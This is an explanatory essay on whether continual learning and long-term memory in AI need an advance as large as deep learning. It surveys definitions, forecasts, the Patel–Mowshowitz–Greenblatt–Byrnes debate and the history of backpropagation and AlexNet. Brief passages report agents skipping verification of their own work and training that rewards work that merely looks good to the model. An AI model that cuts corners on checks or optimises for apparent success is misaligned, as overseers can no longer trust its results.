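# Whether continual learning and long-term memory in AI need a breakthrough as large as deep learning

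## What continual learning and long-term memory mean, and how large a breakthrough can be

Continual learning is the ability of an AI system to keep improving from experience while in use, without losing abilities it already had. Long-term memory is information from past experience that persists across sessions and that the system can use later, wherever it is stored. People have both. The AI models on sale in 2026 have some long-term memory, mostly as stored notes, but little continual learning. Their developers leave most of what the models know unchanged after release.

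Researchers and forecasters disagree about how much has to change before AI can learn on the job and retain what it learns. Some think this needs an idea as large as deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks that has dominated AI research since 2012. Others expect a smaller step, comparable to the first models that reason at length before they answer, or only more engineering. It is less controversial that something is missing. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind and now expects human-level AI in 2028 or 2029, named continuous learning and memory among the unsolved problems in an April 2026 interview, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*.

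### How a language model is made and used

A language model is a neural network, a very large web of simple computing units. Each connection between two units has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the other. The weights start out random, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains. The network receives a stretch of text and predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one), and a training program compares the prediction with the token that really came next. For every weight, the program then works out whether a slightly higher or lower value would have made the error smaller, and moves the weight a little in that direction. After an enormous number of these steps, the weights hold whatever the network has learned about grammar, chemistry or invoicing. Training spreads each fact over many connections instead of storing it in one place.

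Developers follow this with further rounds of training. One kind is reinforcement learning, in which the model's attempts are scored and the training program makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. All of this happens in large blocks before release. The weights then stop changing, so a user who praises a good answer does not alter them. As the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative writes in *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, "When users are talking to the model, it isn't learning."

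Anything a deployed model takes in comes through its context window, the text and other input it can process at one time. The window holds the user's documents and everything the user and the model have written so far. Several models now have room for one to two million tokens, and Transformer equates two million with about 25 novels. A model can adapt a good deal to what is in its window. For example, a model that sees three invoices coded in a company's house style will usually code the fourth the same way. This is called in-context learning, and it doesn't change the model's weights.

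It also ends with the session. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) defines sessions as interactions that happen in separate context windows, so a new session starts without the earlier conversation. The paper describes a system by an internal state *z*, which can include earlier inputs, stored memories and the weights. The system draws its output for an input *x* from a probability distribution, *p*(· | *z*, *x*). In a frozen system *z* keeps its starting value, so the distribution depends only on *x*, and the same question gets the same spread of answers in June as in January, whoever asks it.

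Suppose a wholesaler takes on a new employee and an AI agent (a language model connected to software that lets it carry out multi-step tasks) on the same Monday. Both process supplier invoices. The supervisor tells them that one supplier bills freight separately, so a mismatch with the purchase order is not an error. On Tuesday the employee remembers this, but the agent starts a new session and flags the same kind of invoice again, unless someone has saved the instruction and software puts it back into the context window. Six months later, the employee has also noticed things nobody told her, such as which suppliers send the same bill twice at the end of a quarter. The agent has processed far more invoices than she has, but its weights have not changed since the first Monday.

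Tech.eu's *Devotion AI Labs emerges from stealth to rethink enterprise AI* (2026) makes the same comparison and says companies must guide their models repeatedly, "as though they were new employees". The article profiles a start-up that sells a remedy, so it is better evidence that the complaint exists than of how serious the problem is.

### What counts as continual learning

An older academic literature defines the term by the setting. In *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* it is the kind of problem in which the best agents never stop learning. That suits theory, but it does not help much in deciding whether a given product qualifies. A more usable definition for language-model agents comes from *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, a 2026 series of posts on the forum LessWrong by Subramani, Arike and colleagues. An agent is a continual learner, in their sense,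 if it undergoes persistent updates during deployment, the period in which it is in use. They treat this as nearly a yes-or-no matter. Being good at it is a matter of degree, and an agent is an effective continual learner to the extent that it

- constantly undergoes such updates,
- learns new and useful knowledge and capabilities efficiently through them, and
- does not catastrophically forget what it could already do.

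The employee does well on all three conditions. She learns something most days, often from a single case, and she can still add after learning the freight rule. She also forgets things, but slowly. The third condition is about catastrophic forgetting, a more abrupt loss in which training a network on new material severely damages abilities it had before.

The agent with a saved instruction also passes the yes-or-no test. Subramani and colleagues count files such as CLAUDE.md and SKILL.md, in which coding agents keep insights between sessions, as early forms of continual learning. They also count in-context learning over a very long window, though as a weaker form than a change to the weights that lasts indefinitely. By this definition, continual learning already exists, and the dispute is about how much an agent learns, how few examples it needs, and how much its other abilities suffer.

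Pacchiardi and colleagues don't count new versions released by a developer or one-off fine-tuning (further training of an already trained model on new data) started by a user as continual learning, because neither is continuous, autonomous adaptation. If the wholesaler's vendor swaps in a stronger model in month four, the agent may well get better at invoices, but none of the improvement comes from its four months of work there.

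### Where an update can go

Subramani and colleagues list five components of an agent that can receive lasting updates. The invoice examples here are illustrations.

| Component | What changes | In the invoice job |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers inside the network | Overnight training on the day's corrected invoices |
| Context window | The text in front of the model | Last month's cases, loaded ahead of today's |
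| Memory bank | A store outside the network, holding text or saved internal activity | A searchable file of suppliers' habits |
| Scaffold | The program that calls the model and runs between calls | A second check on every large invoice |
| Tools | Software the agent can operate | A script that matches freight lines to orders |

*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) represents the model's behaviour as π<sub>θ</sub>(· | *c*), where θ is the weights and *c* is the context. For a fixed architecture, experience can change future behaviour only through the weights or the context, and only a weight update changes the network itself. A note in a memory bank has no effect until software copies it into the context.

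Adding experience to the context needs no training and can help on the next task, but the window is finite, so old and new experience have to share the space, and every extra page takes more computation. Experience stored in the weights persists without using the window, but updating the weights takes a lot of computation, and an update that helps with one task can hurt others.

Pacchiardi and colleagues sort the same possibilities by how long they last. Adaptation in the context disappears when the session ends. Adaptation can last across sessions either in an external store, with the weights fixed, or in the system itself, through changes to the weights. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) argues that context and external stores will not be enough for long tasks, because context alone cannot hold all the ability a system accumulates, and a growing store fills up with stale documents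 and poor entries until it supplies mostly noise. A store therefore needs a way to discard entries as well as find them.

### Why a stored note need not become a skill

Transformer compares a chatbot with saved notes to Leonard, the man in the film *Memento* who cannot form new memories and can only look up clues, which he tattoos on his body. The freight rule in the agent's file is limited in the same way, because it helps only if the agent retrieves it for the right invoice and applies it correctly.

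Any of those steps can fail. *Prosaic Continual Learning* describes models that bring up stored notes where they don't belong, and finds that Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, still does this. This is one user's experience, and the same piece reports that newer models handle memory better. But it shows that part of the skill is knowing when a note applies, which the note itself doesn't contain. Skill can also exist without the record. The employee may spot a duplicate bill at a glance without being able to recall any of the invoices she learned from.

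Notes can improve a model's performance considerably. Mirtaheri and colleagues gave a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, a stream of related tasks in each of four environments: repairing one code repository, handling files through a set of apps, taking measurements in a simulated laboratory, and fixing faulty queries to one database. They scored the agent on each task before it could adapt to that task, so any gain had to come from earlier ones. With nothing carried over, it succeeded 28.8% of the time on average. The researchers then replayed its earlier attempts and the feedback on them in the context window, without changing its weights. The best arrangement raised the average to 49.4%.

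The records of those attempts also show that the agent looked fewer things up when it had past experience in view. This was often sensible, but the agent also frequently skipped inspecting the current task and verifying its own work. The researchers then added reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, meaning scores from an automatic check such as a passed test. For every batch of attempts at a task, the method compared each attempt's score with the batch average and adjusted a small set of added weights accordingly. Average success rose only a little further, to 51.6%, but the agent resumed some of its checking. Most of the gain had come from replayed experience, and training improved how the agent used it. The experiment covered only 109 tasks and a small model, so it is far from a test of learning over six months in a job.

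A harder test is whether learning one thing makes the next easier. A mathematician who has mastered hundreds of concepts picks up a new one faster, and may understand the old ones better for it. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* identifies this cumulative learning as the area where language models are weakest. They can often learn a new task well within a context, but there is no universal recipe for carrying that knowledge beyond it. By month six, the employee may need only an afternoon to learn a new supplier's habits, though the first supplier's took her a week. An agent may have notes on nineteen suppliers that don't help it learn the habits of a twentieth.

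### How large an advance can be

In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) sort advances in AI into three sizes. They use this scale to judge what separates GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model at the time, from a well-educated adult.

The smallest size is business as usual, meaning incremental research and engineering. Khoja and Hiscott put audio in this category because voice models from the start-up Sesame AI outperformed those of the largest companies, which suggested to them that those companies had given audio low priority. They also included confident false statements, because Anthropic's models made far fewer of them than OpenAI's.

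The next size is the standard breakthrough, about as large as OpenAI's first reasoning models of 2024. Those were language models trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. Khoja and Hiscott expect continual learning to be a breakthrough of this size. The largest size is the paradigm shift, which reshapes the field, and they measure it against the pretrained Transformer. The Transformer is a network design from 2017, and pretraining means that developers first train it on a vast body of general text, then adapt it to particular uses.

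Khoja and Hiscott do not place deep learning on the scale, but its position follows from its history. The pretrained Transformer was a shift within deep learning, since a Transformer is a deep network that developers train by the same repeated correction of weights as earlier ones. Deep learning made that shift possible and changed how most of the field builds AI, in vision and speech as well as text. An advance as large as deep learning therefore belongs at the upper end of the top class, if not above it.

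A paradigm shift need not be as large as deep learning. A new design could change language modelling as much as the Transformer did and still keep layered networks and their training. Khoja and Hiscott would have to call that a paradigm shift, though it would be smaller than deep learning. The claim that continual learning needs a paradigm shift is easily confused with the claim that it needs a breakthrough as large as deep learning, but it is weaker. Anyone who denies it must also deny the stronger claim.

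In the invoice office, business as usual would mean that better note-keeping and longer context windows eventually make the agent as good as the employee with six months' experience. After a standard breakthrough, developers would keep today's models and add a new kind of training that turns the agent's daily work into lasting skill. After a deep-learning-scale breakthrough, most developers would build a different kind of system, perhaps one with no separate training period. Size here means how much existing practice an advance replaces rather than how hard it is to find, since even a modest change to a training method can take many years to find.

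Five questions help place an advance on this scale. The modest experiment by Mirtaheri and colleagues shows how they apply.

1. **What was new?** Mainly the comparison: replayed experience and weight updates, alone and together, on the same tasks under the same rules.
2. **What already existed?** Nearly every component. The technique for training a small set of added weights dates from 2022 and the reinforcement-learning method from 2024.
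3. **How long did it take?** Two years separate that learning method from this use of it. The count should start when the last necessary ingredient became available as well as when someone first had the idea, because a long wait for data or computing power is different from a long search for a concept.
4. **At what scale does it work?** Nine billion weights, and between 21 and 44 tasks in each environment. A method that works at this size may fail, or cost too much, in a leading commercial model with millions of users.
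5. **What is still missing?** Months of varied work, for one thing. The experiment tested adaptation to one environment at a time, and its authors distinguish that from the traditional concern of continual learning, which is whether a model keeps its general abilities as its tasks change.

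## Why some expect an advance as large as deep learning, and why others do not

People who expect a very large advance seldom write out the whole argument. Pieced together from several essays, it has four steps:

1. To do most skilled jobs as well as people do, an AI system must learn on the job.
2. Present models do not learn on the job.
3. The methods behind present models, improved in the ordinary way, will not lead to such learning.
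4. So the field needs a new principle, about as large as deep learning.

If the earlier steps of this argument hold, they show that AI needs something new, but not that the advance must be as large as deep learning. The first reasoning models were also new, and their developers built them from existing language models. The argument also has to show that developers can't add the missing ability to the networks and training methods they already use. Most people in this dispute, including some who are pessimistic about present models, don't try to show that.

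### Whether skilled work requires learning on the job

Dwarkesh Patel (2025), who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, argued in a June essay that continual learning and long-term memory do need a breakthrough as large as deep learning. He had spent over a hundred hours building small language-model tools for the show, which tidied automatic transcripts, suggested clips to post and drafted essays with him. He rated the results five out of ten, and his main complaint was that he had no way to improve them. Four paragraphs into an essay, after enough corrections, the model would start to make good suggestions, but it lost what it had learned when the session ended. His human editors had become very good by noticing small things about the audience and their own work, without anyone designing a training programme for each part of their job.

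He thinks written instructions do not close the gap. He asks the reader to imagine teaching the saxophone to a series of students, each of whom gets one attempt. When a student makes a mistake, the teacher sends them away and writes down what went wrong. The next student reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker without practice. No student would learn to play this way, however good the notes became.

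A second essay, *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2025), describes a dinner with a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist had recently been examining slides to decide whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. The researcher replied that image classification was a textbook problem and that they could easily train a model for it. Patel thinks the researcher missed the point, because a training run for the way one laboratory prepares its slides would not cover that laboratory's next small task, and building a new one each time would not be worthwhile. He argues that human workers are valuable because they don't need a special training run for each small task.

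Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, doubts that so much depends on continual learning. He argues that if models stopped improving tomorrow, companies would reorganise their work around what the models can already do, and the effect would still be enormous. He also thinks the comparison with employees overstates how quickly new employees become useful. Some employers lose money on a new recruit for years, and an American doctor needs a first degree, four years of medical school and four more of residency. Hardly any company has put comparable effort into fitting an AI system to one role. Unlike the music teacher in the saxophone analogy, a user of a language model can restart the same model from the same state as often as necessary, and give it purpose-built tools and millions of words of notes.

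Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, argues in *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning* that trying to make AI more like a human worker holds the technology back. He thinks language models need not replace employees one for one, and that they will learn continually in their own way, just as they reason in their own way. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued more narrowly in a reply printed under Patel's June essay that for most useful tasks, something other than the inability to learn on the job was holding the models back. In programming, he wrote, they still did worse than a person with three hours to spend, usually because they were confused or bad at carrying out a plan.

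Greenblatt's reply described mid-2025, and it becomes weaker as models get better at long tasks. Once an agent can handle every invoice that arrives on a given day, it differs from an employee with six months' experience only in what she learned during those months. Mowshowitz's reply is less affected by this progress, because a company can redesign its invoice handling so that the experience matters less. Patel disputes the suggestion that companies have simply been slow to do so. He borrows Steven Byrnes's point that skilled immigrants fit into an economy at once, and argues that an AI system that could absorb a firm's records within minutes should be easier to take on than a person.

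An AI system seems to need to learn on the job if it is to take over a whole job, with all its unwritten local knowledge, but it may not need to do so to change the economy or make discoveries. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* gives the example of mathematics, where a person may pick up a new field more efficiently than a language model, but the model may still contribute new insights to it.

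### What a score of zero means

Current models clearly seem unable to learn continually, since developers deploy them with fixed weights. *A Definition of AGI*, an October 2025 paper whose lead author is Dan Hendrycks, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI system that matches the range and skill of a well-educated adult. The paper divides human ability into ten broad domains, each worth a tenth of the total score. The domains follow the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification that psychologists built from a century of test results. GPT-4 scored 27% overall and GPT-5 scored 57%, but both scored zero for long-term memory storage. Khoja and Hiscott report that this was the only domain in which both models scored zero.

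The domains have equal weight, so GPT-5 earned its 57 points from nine domains worth 90, or about 63% of the points available in them. A model that was perfect in those nine but had no long-term memory storage would score 90%, short of the 95% mark used in a forecast by Khoja, one of the paper's authors. Under this definition, no system can count as AGI without lasting learning. The definition makes the first premise true by stipulation, so it gives people who doubt the premise little reason to accept it.

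*A Definition of AGI* adapts tests that psychologists designed for people, and Khoja and Hiscott mention benchmarks for each domain. But Henning notes in *Continual Learning*, an essay on the paper, that it gives little detail on how individual abilities were scored. Khoja and Hiscott attribute the zero to the models' frozen weights and the loss of everything at the end of a session. They do not accept a long context window as a substitute, and call loading weeks of earlier material into it a "capability contortion" that gives a false impression of memory and becomes impractical over months. Subramani, Arike and colleagues count an agent's saved notes as an early form of continual learning, and by that standard the score would presumably be above zero. The scores also cover only two models, the later one from August 2025, so they cannot show whether the memory functions of 2026 would earn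 any marks.

Henning argues that if AGI requires long-term memory, any confident date for AGI is an illusion. In most areas of AI, researchers can plot performance over time or against computing power and extend the line. For long-term memory, they have scores from only two models, both zero, so they have no line to extend.

The inference depends on whether the test can detect partial progress. A test that gives credit only for complete success gives zero both to a system that has made no progress and to one that has nearly succeeded. Finer measures do show differences. Mirtaheri and colleagues found that the gains from replayed experience varied with the method and lay somewhere between nothing and human-level learning. Parth Asawa, a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, has given a talk on benchmarks that track how much an agent learns instead of how much it already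 knows. The topics include efficiency with database queries and concept drift, where the right answers change over time. Such benchmarks could supply the trend line that Henning finds lacking, but they need results from several years of models before anyone can extend it.

Henning is right that nobody has such a trend line now. But without one, the solution could come sooner or later than expected, and the lack of a trend is not by itself evidence that the solution is far away or must be a large advance.

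### Whether present methods lead there

Patel gave two reasons to think they do not. In June he wrote that he could see no obvious way to fit continuous learning into current language models. Developers can train a model further with reinforcement learning, but someone has to build a practice environment for each skill and a way to score the attempts. He could imagine a model that turned a user's general remarks into its own practice problems and trained on them, but that sounded very hard to him, and he did not know how well it would generalize to different kinds of work.

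By December Patel had found a second reason. The laboratories were buying environments, built by a whole supply chain of companies, in which models practise using a web browser or making a financial model in Excel. He argues that if models will soon learn such things for themselves, this preparation is pointless, and if they won't, AGI is not close. People do not need to rehearse every program they might one day use. He quotes Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, who compares the billions spent on worked examples from doctors and PhDs with the expert systems of an earlier era, when companies paid specialists to turn their knowledge into rules for a computer. Patel sees a similar problem in robotics. People learn to operate existing robots by remote control with very little practice, so he concludes that the hardware is good enough. In his view, companies have to send people into a thousand homes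 to record how to fold laundry because they lack AI that can learn as readily.

Patel anticipates two answers. One is that the laboratories are building an automated AI researcher, which will then discover how to make machines learn. He finds it implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem that people have worked on for most of a century, and he points out that such a researcher would not need to know how to make PowerPoint slides. The other answer is that teaching a common skill once, before release, costs less than teaching it again for every customer. Patel agrees for browsers and other common tools, but not for knowledge specific to one company, which he thinks most jobs require a lot of.

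The spending suggests that the laboratories do not count on a solution within months, but it does not show how large they think the solution will be. A laboratory that expected a human-like learner in three years would still pay for Excel skills that it could sell this year. So would one that thought the learner might arrive next year and wanted insurance.

In his reply to the June essay, Greenblatt disputes that reinforcement learning differs in kind from how people learn at work. He guesses that a person mostly notices that something went well or badly, either from a colleague or from the result, and then adjusts. A model could train on the same two signals. It would do worse at present because it learns little from each example and is less reliable at judging its own work, especially once training rewards it for work that merely looks good to it. Greenblatt regards both weaknesses as differences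 of degree, and both were improving.

If he is right, no new principle is necessary, only a great deal of progress along two lines that researchers already follow. The first line is the weak point. In the invoice office, a supervisor can tell the agent that it got the freight rule wrong. But much of what an employee learns in six months comes with no clear signal, and a model that misjudges its own results will reinforce its mistakes.

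Some people inside the laboratories have sounded more confident. According to Transformer, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in August 2025 that his company had some evidence that continual learning would be easier than it looks. In an interview that month, quoted by Khoja and Hiscott, he mentioned training models to be especially good at learning within the context window, and perhaps changing their weights while they read it. He described these ideas as very close to existing ones. Amodei sees unpublished results, but his company also gains if investors share his view. He gave no details of the evidence, so outsiders cannot assess it. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, also has access to unpublished work, and Transformer reports that he agreed with Patel.

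Lambert is optimistic for a different reason. He expects larger and better language-model systems to pick up context so quickly that users will be unable to tell the result from human learning, with no special algorithm for it. *Prosaic Continual Learning* similarly argues that context and stored memories can replace changes to the weights for most practical purposes. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* focuses on the weights instead. It describes today's models as having two superhuman memories, one in the weights and one in the context window, with no way to move information from one to the other, and suggests that recent research may be close to providing one.

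### Byrnes's argument about imitation

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, made a more precise argument in March 2026. Pretraining makes a language model imitate human text, and the people who wrote that text were often learning as they went. Byrnes argues that imitating many such learners cannot, in practice, give a model their ability to learn in a form it could go on using with frozen weights.

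His standard of real learning is a program such as the deep Q network of 2013, a neural network that learned to play Atari video games. It has one rule for choosing the next move and another for permanently changing its weights in the light of what happened. It begins with random play and becomes expert without seeing an expert, and what it learns late builds on what it learned early. He places the human brain in the same broad class. The argument then runs as follows:

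1. Let a Transformer watch a deep Q network learn the game Breakout, from random play through a million rounds of improvement, and train the Transformer to predict each next move.
2. Freeze the Transformer's weights and let it play on by itself, always making the move it predicts.
3. Ask whether it will go on improving for another ten million moves, until it plays far better than anything it watched.
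4. The deep Q network improves because its rule keeps changing its weights, and each change depends on the ones before. The frozen Transformer would have to reproduce the effect of all those changes using only the temporary activity inside it as it processes its context window.
5. The only practical way to find out where millions of such changes lead is to make them. But a system that makes them is running the learning algorithm, and has stopped imitating it.

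At each step, the deep Q network's update rule computes new weights from the current weights and the latest experience, so its play after ten million steps depends on ten million updates made in sequence. The imitator has fixed weights and a record of the experience. To choose the same move, it has to work out the effect of all ten million updates from that record in one pass through its layers. One of Byrnes's readers argued that a Transformer with *D* layers can carry out at most on the order of *D* steps of gradient descent (the repeated small correction of weights) in a pass, however long its context window is.

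Byrnes accepts that an ideal imitator could do this, because with unlimited computing power it could search through every possible program, find the deep Q network's learning algorithm and run it. But a real Transformer can only become one of the functions that its layers can compute. He applies the same distinction to people. A model may imitate someone called Joe as he is today, or Joe after a month of studying a branch of mathematics. It can't imitate Joe's learning during that month, at least not in a way that would extend to years spent creating a field that is absent from its training data.

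His readers' most serious objection was that a language model does not have to learn in one pass. Each token it writes becomes part of its input, so a conclusion from the last layer can reach the first layer on the next pass. A reasoning model does this thousands of times. It could write explanations for itself of what it has worked out, and reinforcement learning could train it to write useful ones.

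Byrnes answers with a thought experiment. Suppose developers removed all linear algebra from a model's training data and then put a linear algebra textbook in its context window. The subject's concepts build on one another, and no one can make sense of eigenvectors before understanding matrix multiplication. Byrnes argues that because the model's weights stay the same from one pass to the next, it would understand its own notes no better than it understood the textbook. A human student can understand her notes when she returns to them weeks later because her brain has changed. The objector conceded that present models would fail this test, but thought that training might teach a later model to write in a form its early layers could absorb quickly. The internal activity that the model stores for earlier text would then do much the same job as new weights. Byrnes says that nobody has run the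 experiment, so both views are still predictions.

Others replied with experiments in which a network trained on the learning histories of other agents had seemed to continue learning. Byrnes asked whether the imitator ever found a strategy better than the best it had seen. If not, it may only have learned the solution sooner, like someone who watches a friend discover an opponent's weak point in a video game. One reader had cited a graph as an example of such an improvement, then admitted misreading it. Another reader trained a recurrent network, which carries an internal state forward from step to step, to imitate a rule for choosing among options with unknown payoffs. Although its training runs lasted only 50 steps, the network went on learning up to the hundredth step. The task is tiny, but the result fits a further objection, that the Transformer's fixed depth is more of an obstacle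 than imitation itself. Byrnes allows that a recurrent network with a huge internal state could imitate a learning algorithm in principle, but he does not believe that anyone could train one to do it, or run it at a tolerable cost.

Even if the argument is right, it applies only while the weights stay frozen, and developers can change them. One critic had long agreed with Byrnes that learning in the context window would not be enough, but found that this belief had made his forecasts worse. He now leans towards betting that slightly cleverer rounds of fine-tuning will suffice. Byrnes disagrees because he also believes that no closed system of language models can invent useful new concepts and train them into its own weights, though he gives no argument for this. When a reader cited a recent system for mathematical discovery as a counterexample, Byrnes replied that it relied on a proof checker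 to identify correct results, whereas people did mathematics for centuries without one.

That second belief is much more directly relevant to how large an advance is needed. If Byrnes is right about it, a language model is the wrong kind of learner, but if not, a better routine for collecting experience and fine-tuning the model on it may be enough.

### From something new to something as large as deep learning

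Byrnes expects someone to invent real continual learning eventually, but he does not predict the end of deep learning. He expects the invention to consist of ordinary code that updates a network's weights, perhaps by gradient descent, which developers already use. Such an invention could displace the language model, and so count as a paradigm shift, without being as large an advance as deep learning.

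Patel's forecast is milder still. In his December essay, he expects continual learning to progress much as in-context learning did. In-context learning was already impressive in GPT-3 in 2020 and has improved ever since, though no one has declared it solved. He expects a lab to release a first version and its competitors to work out how it was done and copy it, but he thinks human-level learning will take years more. He predicts slow, difficult progress rather than a revolution, although he is often cited as the leading pessimist.

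A stronger candidate for a deep-learning-scale change is the proposal that Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik made in March 2026. They would divide an AI system into separate systems for observation, action and control. People now do much of the controlling, since developers choose the data, decide when a model trains and stop when they are satisfied. Bing Liu, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Chicago who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that this dependence on data prepared by people is one of the unsolved problems. A system that learned as people do would have to gather its own training data from its experience, work out what problem it faced and learn new material without overwriting the old. Building this control into the machine would replace far more of current practice than adding one stage of training. Still, the proposal does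 not prove that a smaller change would fail, and each of the separate systems could itself be a deep network.

*What are the real problems of continual learning?* leaves open whether an advance as large as deep learning is needed. It may be enough to combine existing methods, so that a model writes notes, retrieves them and then trains on them, and cost may be the main obstacle. Or developers may have to remove the boundary between what a model learns in its context window and what it learns in its weights. Brains also have several learning systems, but these overlap, and connections between neurons change over periods from milliseconds to a lifetime. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, expects a major update to the algorithms behind language models. The publication Transformer quotes him as saying that the field is "three or four or five" big papers from a solution, which could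 mean one large shift or several ordinary advances.

In his essay, Lambert calls continual learning unimportant for the present course of AI, but he also expects a new type of AI to emerge once researchers solve it. He seems to agree with the pessimists that true continual learning would be a big change, but to disagree that progress in AI has to wait for it.

The clearest predictions of a smaller advance come from Khoja and Hiscott and from Mowshowitz. Khoja and Hiscott call continual learning the most uncertain of the gaps between today's models and AGI, and the only one that needs a breakthrough. But they think a standard breakthrough may be enough, because the leading companies now put substantial attention and money into the problem, and because people such as Amodei describe promising ideas close to current practice. Both points make an early solution more likely, but they don't establish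 how large an advance it will take, since those ideas could still fail in a well-funded field.

Mowshowitz, taking a user's point of view, also expects an advance of that size. To him, many of Patel's complaints seem to be matters of technique. For example, a model may undo a hard-won improvement to a program because a summary left out the reason for it, and a comment in the code giving the reason might prevent this. Mowshowitz guesses that about ten such tricks would help a lot, and that a technique on the level of the one behind reasoning models could get systems to revise heavily after a single case, as people do. He reports a similar remark by Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, who thought this was the sort of limitation that holds until someone finds a "magic trick", as happened with reinforcement learning on a model's written reasoning.

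The comparison is a reasonable warning to pessimists, because a limitation can look fundamental until a fairly simple method removes it. But it is a weak basis for a forecast, because people remember the obstacles that simple methods removed and tend to forget the ones that remained.

### Data efficiency and generalization

Another objection is that people in this debate expect too much of continual learning. Suppose researchers solved the problem in the narrow sense, so that a model's weights changed every day and it forgot nothing important. It could still need thousands of examples to learn what a person learns from one, and still fail to apply the lesson to a slightly different case. In the invoice office, it would learn the freight rule permanently after several hundred corrections, then miss the same arrangement when another supplier called it "carriage".

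Patel wants a system that learns from a spoken remark or from its own experience and then generalizes, as a human employee does. Such a system would have to make lasting updates, learn from few examples and apply what it learned widely. Someone who has only lasting updates in mind can reasonably call the problem an engineering task, while someone who means all three abilities can reasonably compare the advance needed to deep learning.

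Greenblatt's reply to Patel roughly estimates the value of the second item. He estimates that a human brain performs perhaps 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> arithmetic operations in a lifetime, and he expected training runs to reach 10<sup>27</sup> operations soon, or about 3,000 lifetimes. If a machine could learn as much from each example as the most capable people do, using no more computation than the brain does, such a run would produce something vastly superhuman almost at once. He concludes that AI will either stay less efficient than people for some time or have to use more computation on each example. He also expects AI companies to get around the weakness with other methods, such as many practice environments and far more data than any person sees, and to automate AI research before any model learns on the job as well as the best human learners.

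One such method is to pool experience. A thousand copies of an agent can work in a thousand offices, and Patel himself thinks that merging what they learn could lead to something like superintelligence without further advances in algorithms. Even if each copy learns slowly, together they might keep pace with a quick learner. This works for knowledge that the offices share, such as how a common accounting program behaves. It helps much less with the rule that one supplier bills freight separately, which an agent can learn in only one office and which may come up twice a month.

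## The first yardstick: how deep learning arrived

Deep learning took over computer vision soon after 2012 and most of AI research within a few years. Most of its central ideas were already more than twenty years old. So people who predict that continual learning will need an equally large advance may mean either that someone has to discover a new principle or that an old idea has to start working.

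### From backpropagation to deep networks

To train a deep network, a program must know how much each weight contributed to an error, including weights many layers away from the output. Backpropagation calculates this in two passes. In the forward pass, each layer computes its outputs from those of the layer below, and the program compares the final outputs with the correct ones. In the backward pass, the program works down from the top, using the chain rule of calculus to find how much a small change in each unit's input would have changed the error. It then changes the weight from unit *i* to unit *j* by

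Δ*w* = −ε · (∂*E*/∂*x*<sub>j</sub>) · *y*<sub>i</sub>

where *E* is the total error, *x*<sub>j</sub> is the total input to unit *j*, *y*<sub>i</sub> is the output of unit *i*, and ε is a small number that sets the size of the step. One backward pass gives the correction for every weight in the network.

Versions of backpropagation date from the 1970s, and several groups found it independently. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) made it widely known. One demonstration used two family trees of the same shape, one English and one Italian, which together contained 104 facts such as who was whose aunt. After training on 100 of these facts, a network got the other four right. Its intermediate units had learned to represent a person's nationality, generation and branch of the family, though the input identified each person only by a separate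 code. In earlier networks, designers had fixed such intermediate features by hand.

Convolutional networks, which suit images, followed in 1989. They apply the same small set of weights at every position in an image, so a network that learns to detect an edge in one corner can detect it anywhere and has far fewer weights to learn. LeCun, Boser and colleagues used one to read zip codes for the U.S. Postal Service in *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network* (1989). It made errors on 1% of the digits after rejecting about 9%. *Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition* (1989) describes a single network that learned the whole task, from the image of a character to its classification. It had fewer than 10,000 weights and learned from 7,291 images. In the same year, psychologists described catastrophic forgetting, an obstacle to continual learning, in networks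 trained by backpropagation.

Researchers then struggled to train networks with many layers, which should have been the most powerful. Many concluded that a deep network could not learn well from random starting weights. In *A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets*, Hinton, Osindero and Teh (2006) avoided this problem by training one layer at a time, each on the output of the layer below. They then used the result as the starting point for a slower procedure that adjusted the whole network. Their network, which had three hidden layers (layers between input and output), learned to model images of handwritten digits together with their labels.

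The designers of the network that won the 2012 ImageNet competition started from small random weights, without the preliminary layer-by-layer training that had looked like the missing idea. They left it out to keep their experiments simple, though they expected it to help.

### What was new in 2012

Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, then at the University of Toronto, described that network, now usually called AlexNet, in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. They entered it in an annual contest that used part of ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. Entrants had about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 categories, and their programs could offer five labels for each test image. AlexNet's five labels were all wrong for 15.3% of the test images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

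The winning figure came from averaging seven networks, two of which had first trained on the full ImageNet collection. A single network had an error rate of 18.2%, still eight points lower than the runner-up, which averaged several classifiers built on hand-designed features. Such a large improvement was unusual. On the 2010 contest images, the best published error rate had fallen from 28.2% to 25.7% since that contest, and AlexNet reduced it to 17.0%.

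AlexNet had 60 million weights, about 6,000 times as many as the zip code network. Three techniques helped to make training at this size practical:

- **Rectified units.** A rectified unit outputs zero when its input is negative and otherwise passes the input on unchanged. The older kind of unit levels off at large inputs, which slows learning. In a small test, a network with rectified units reached the same training error six times faster.
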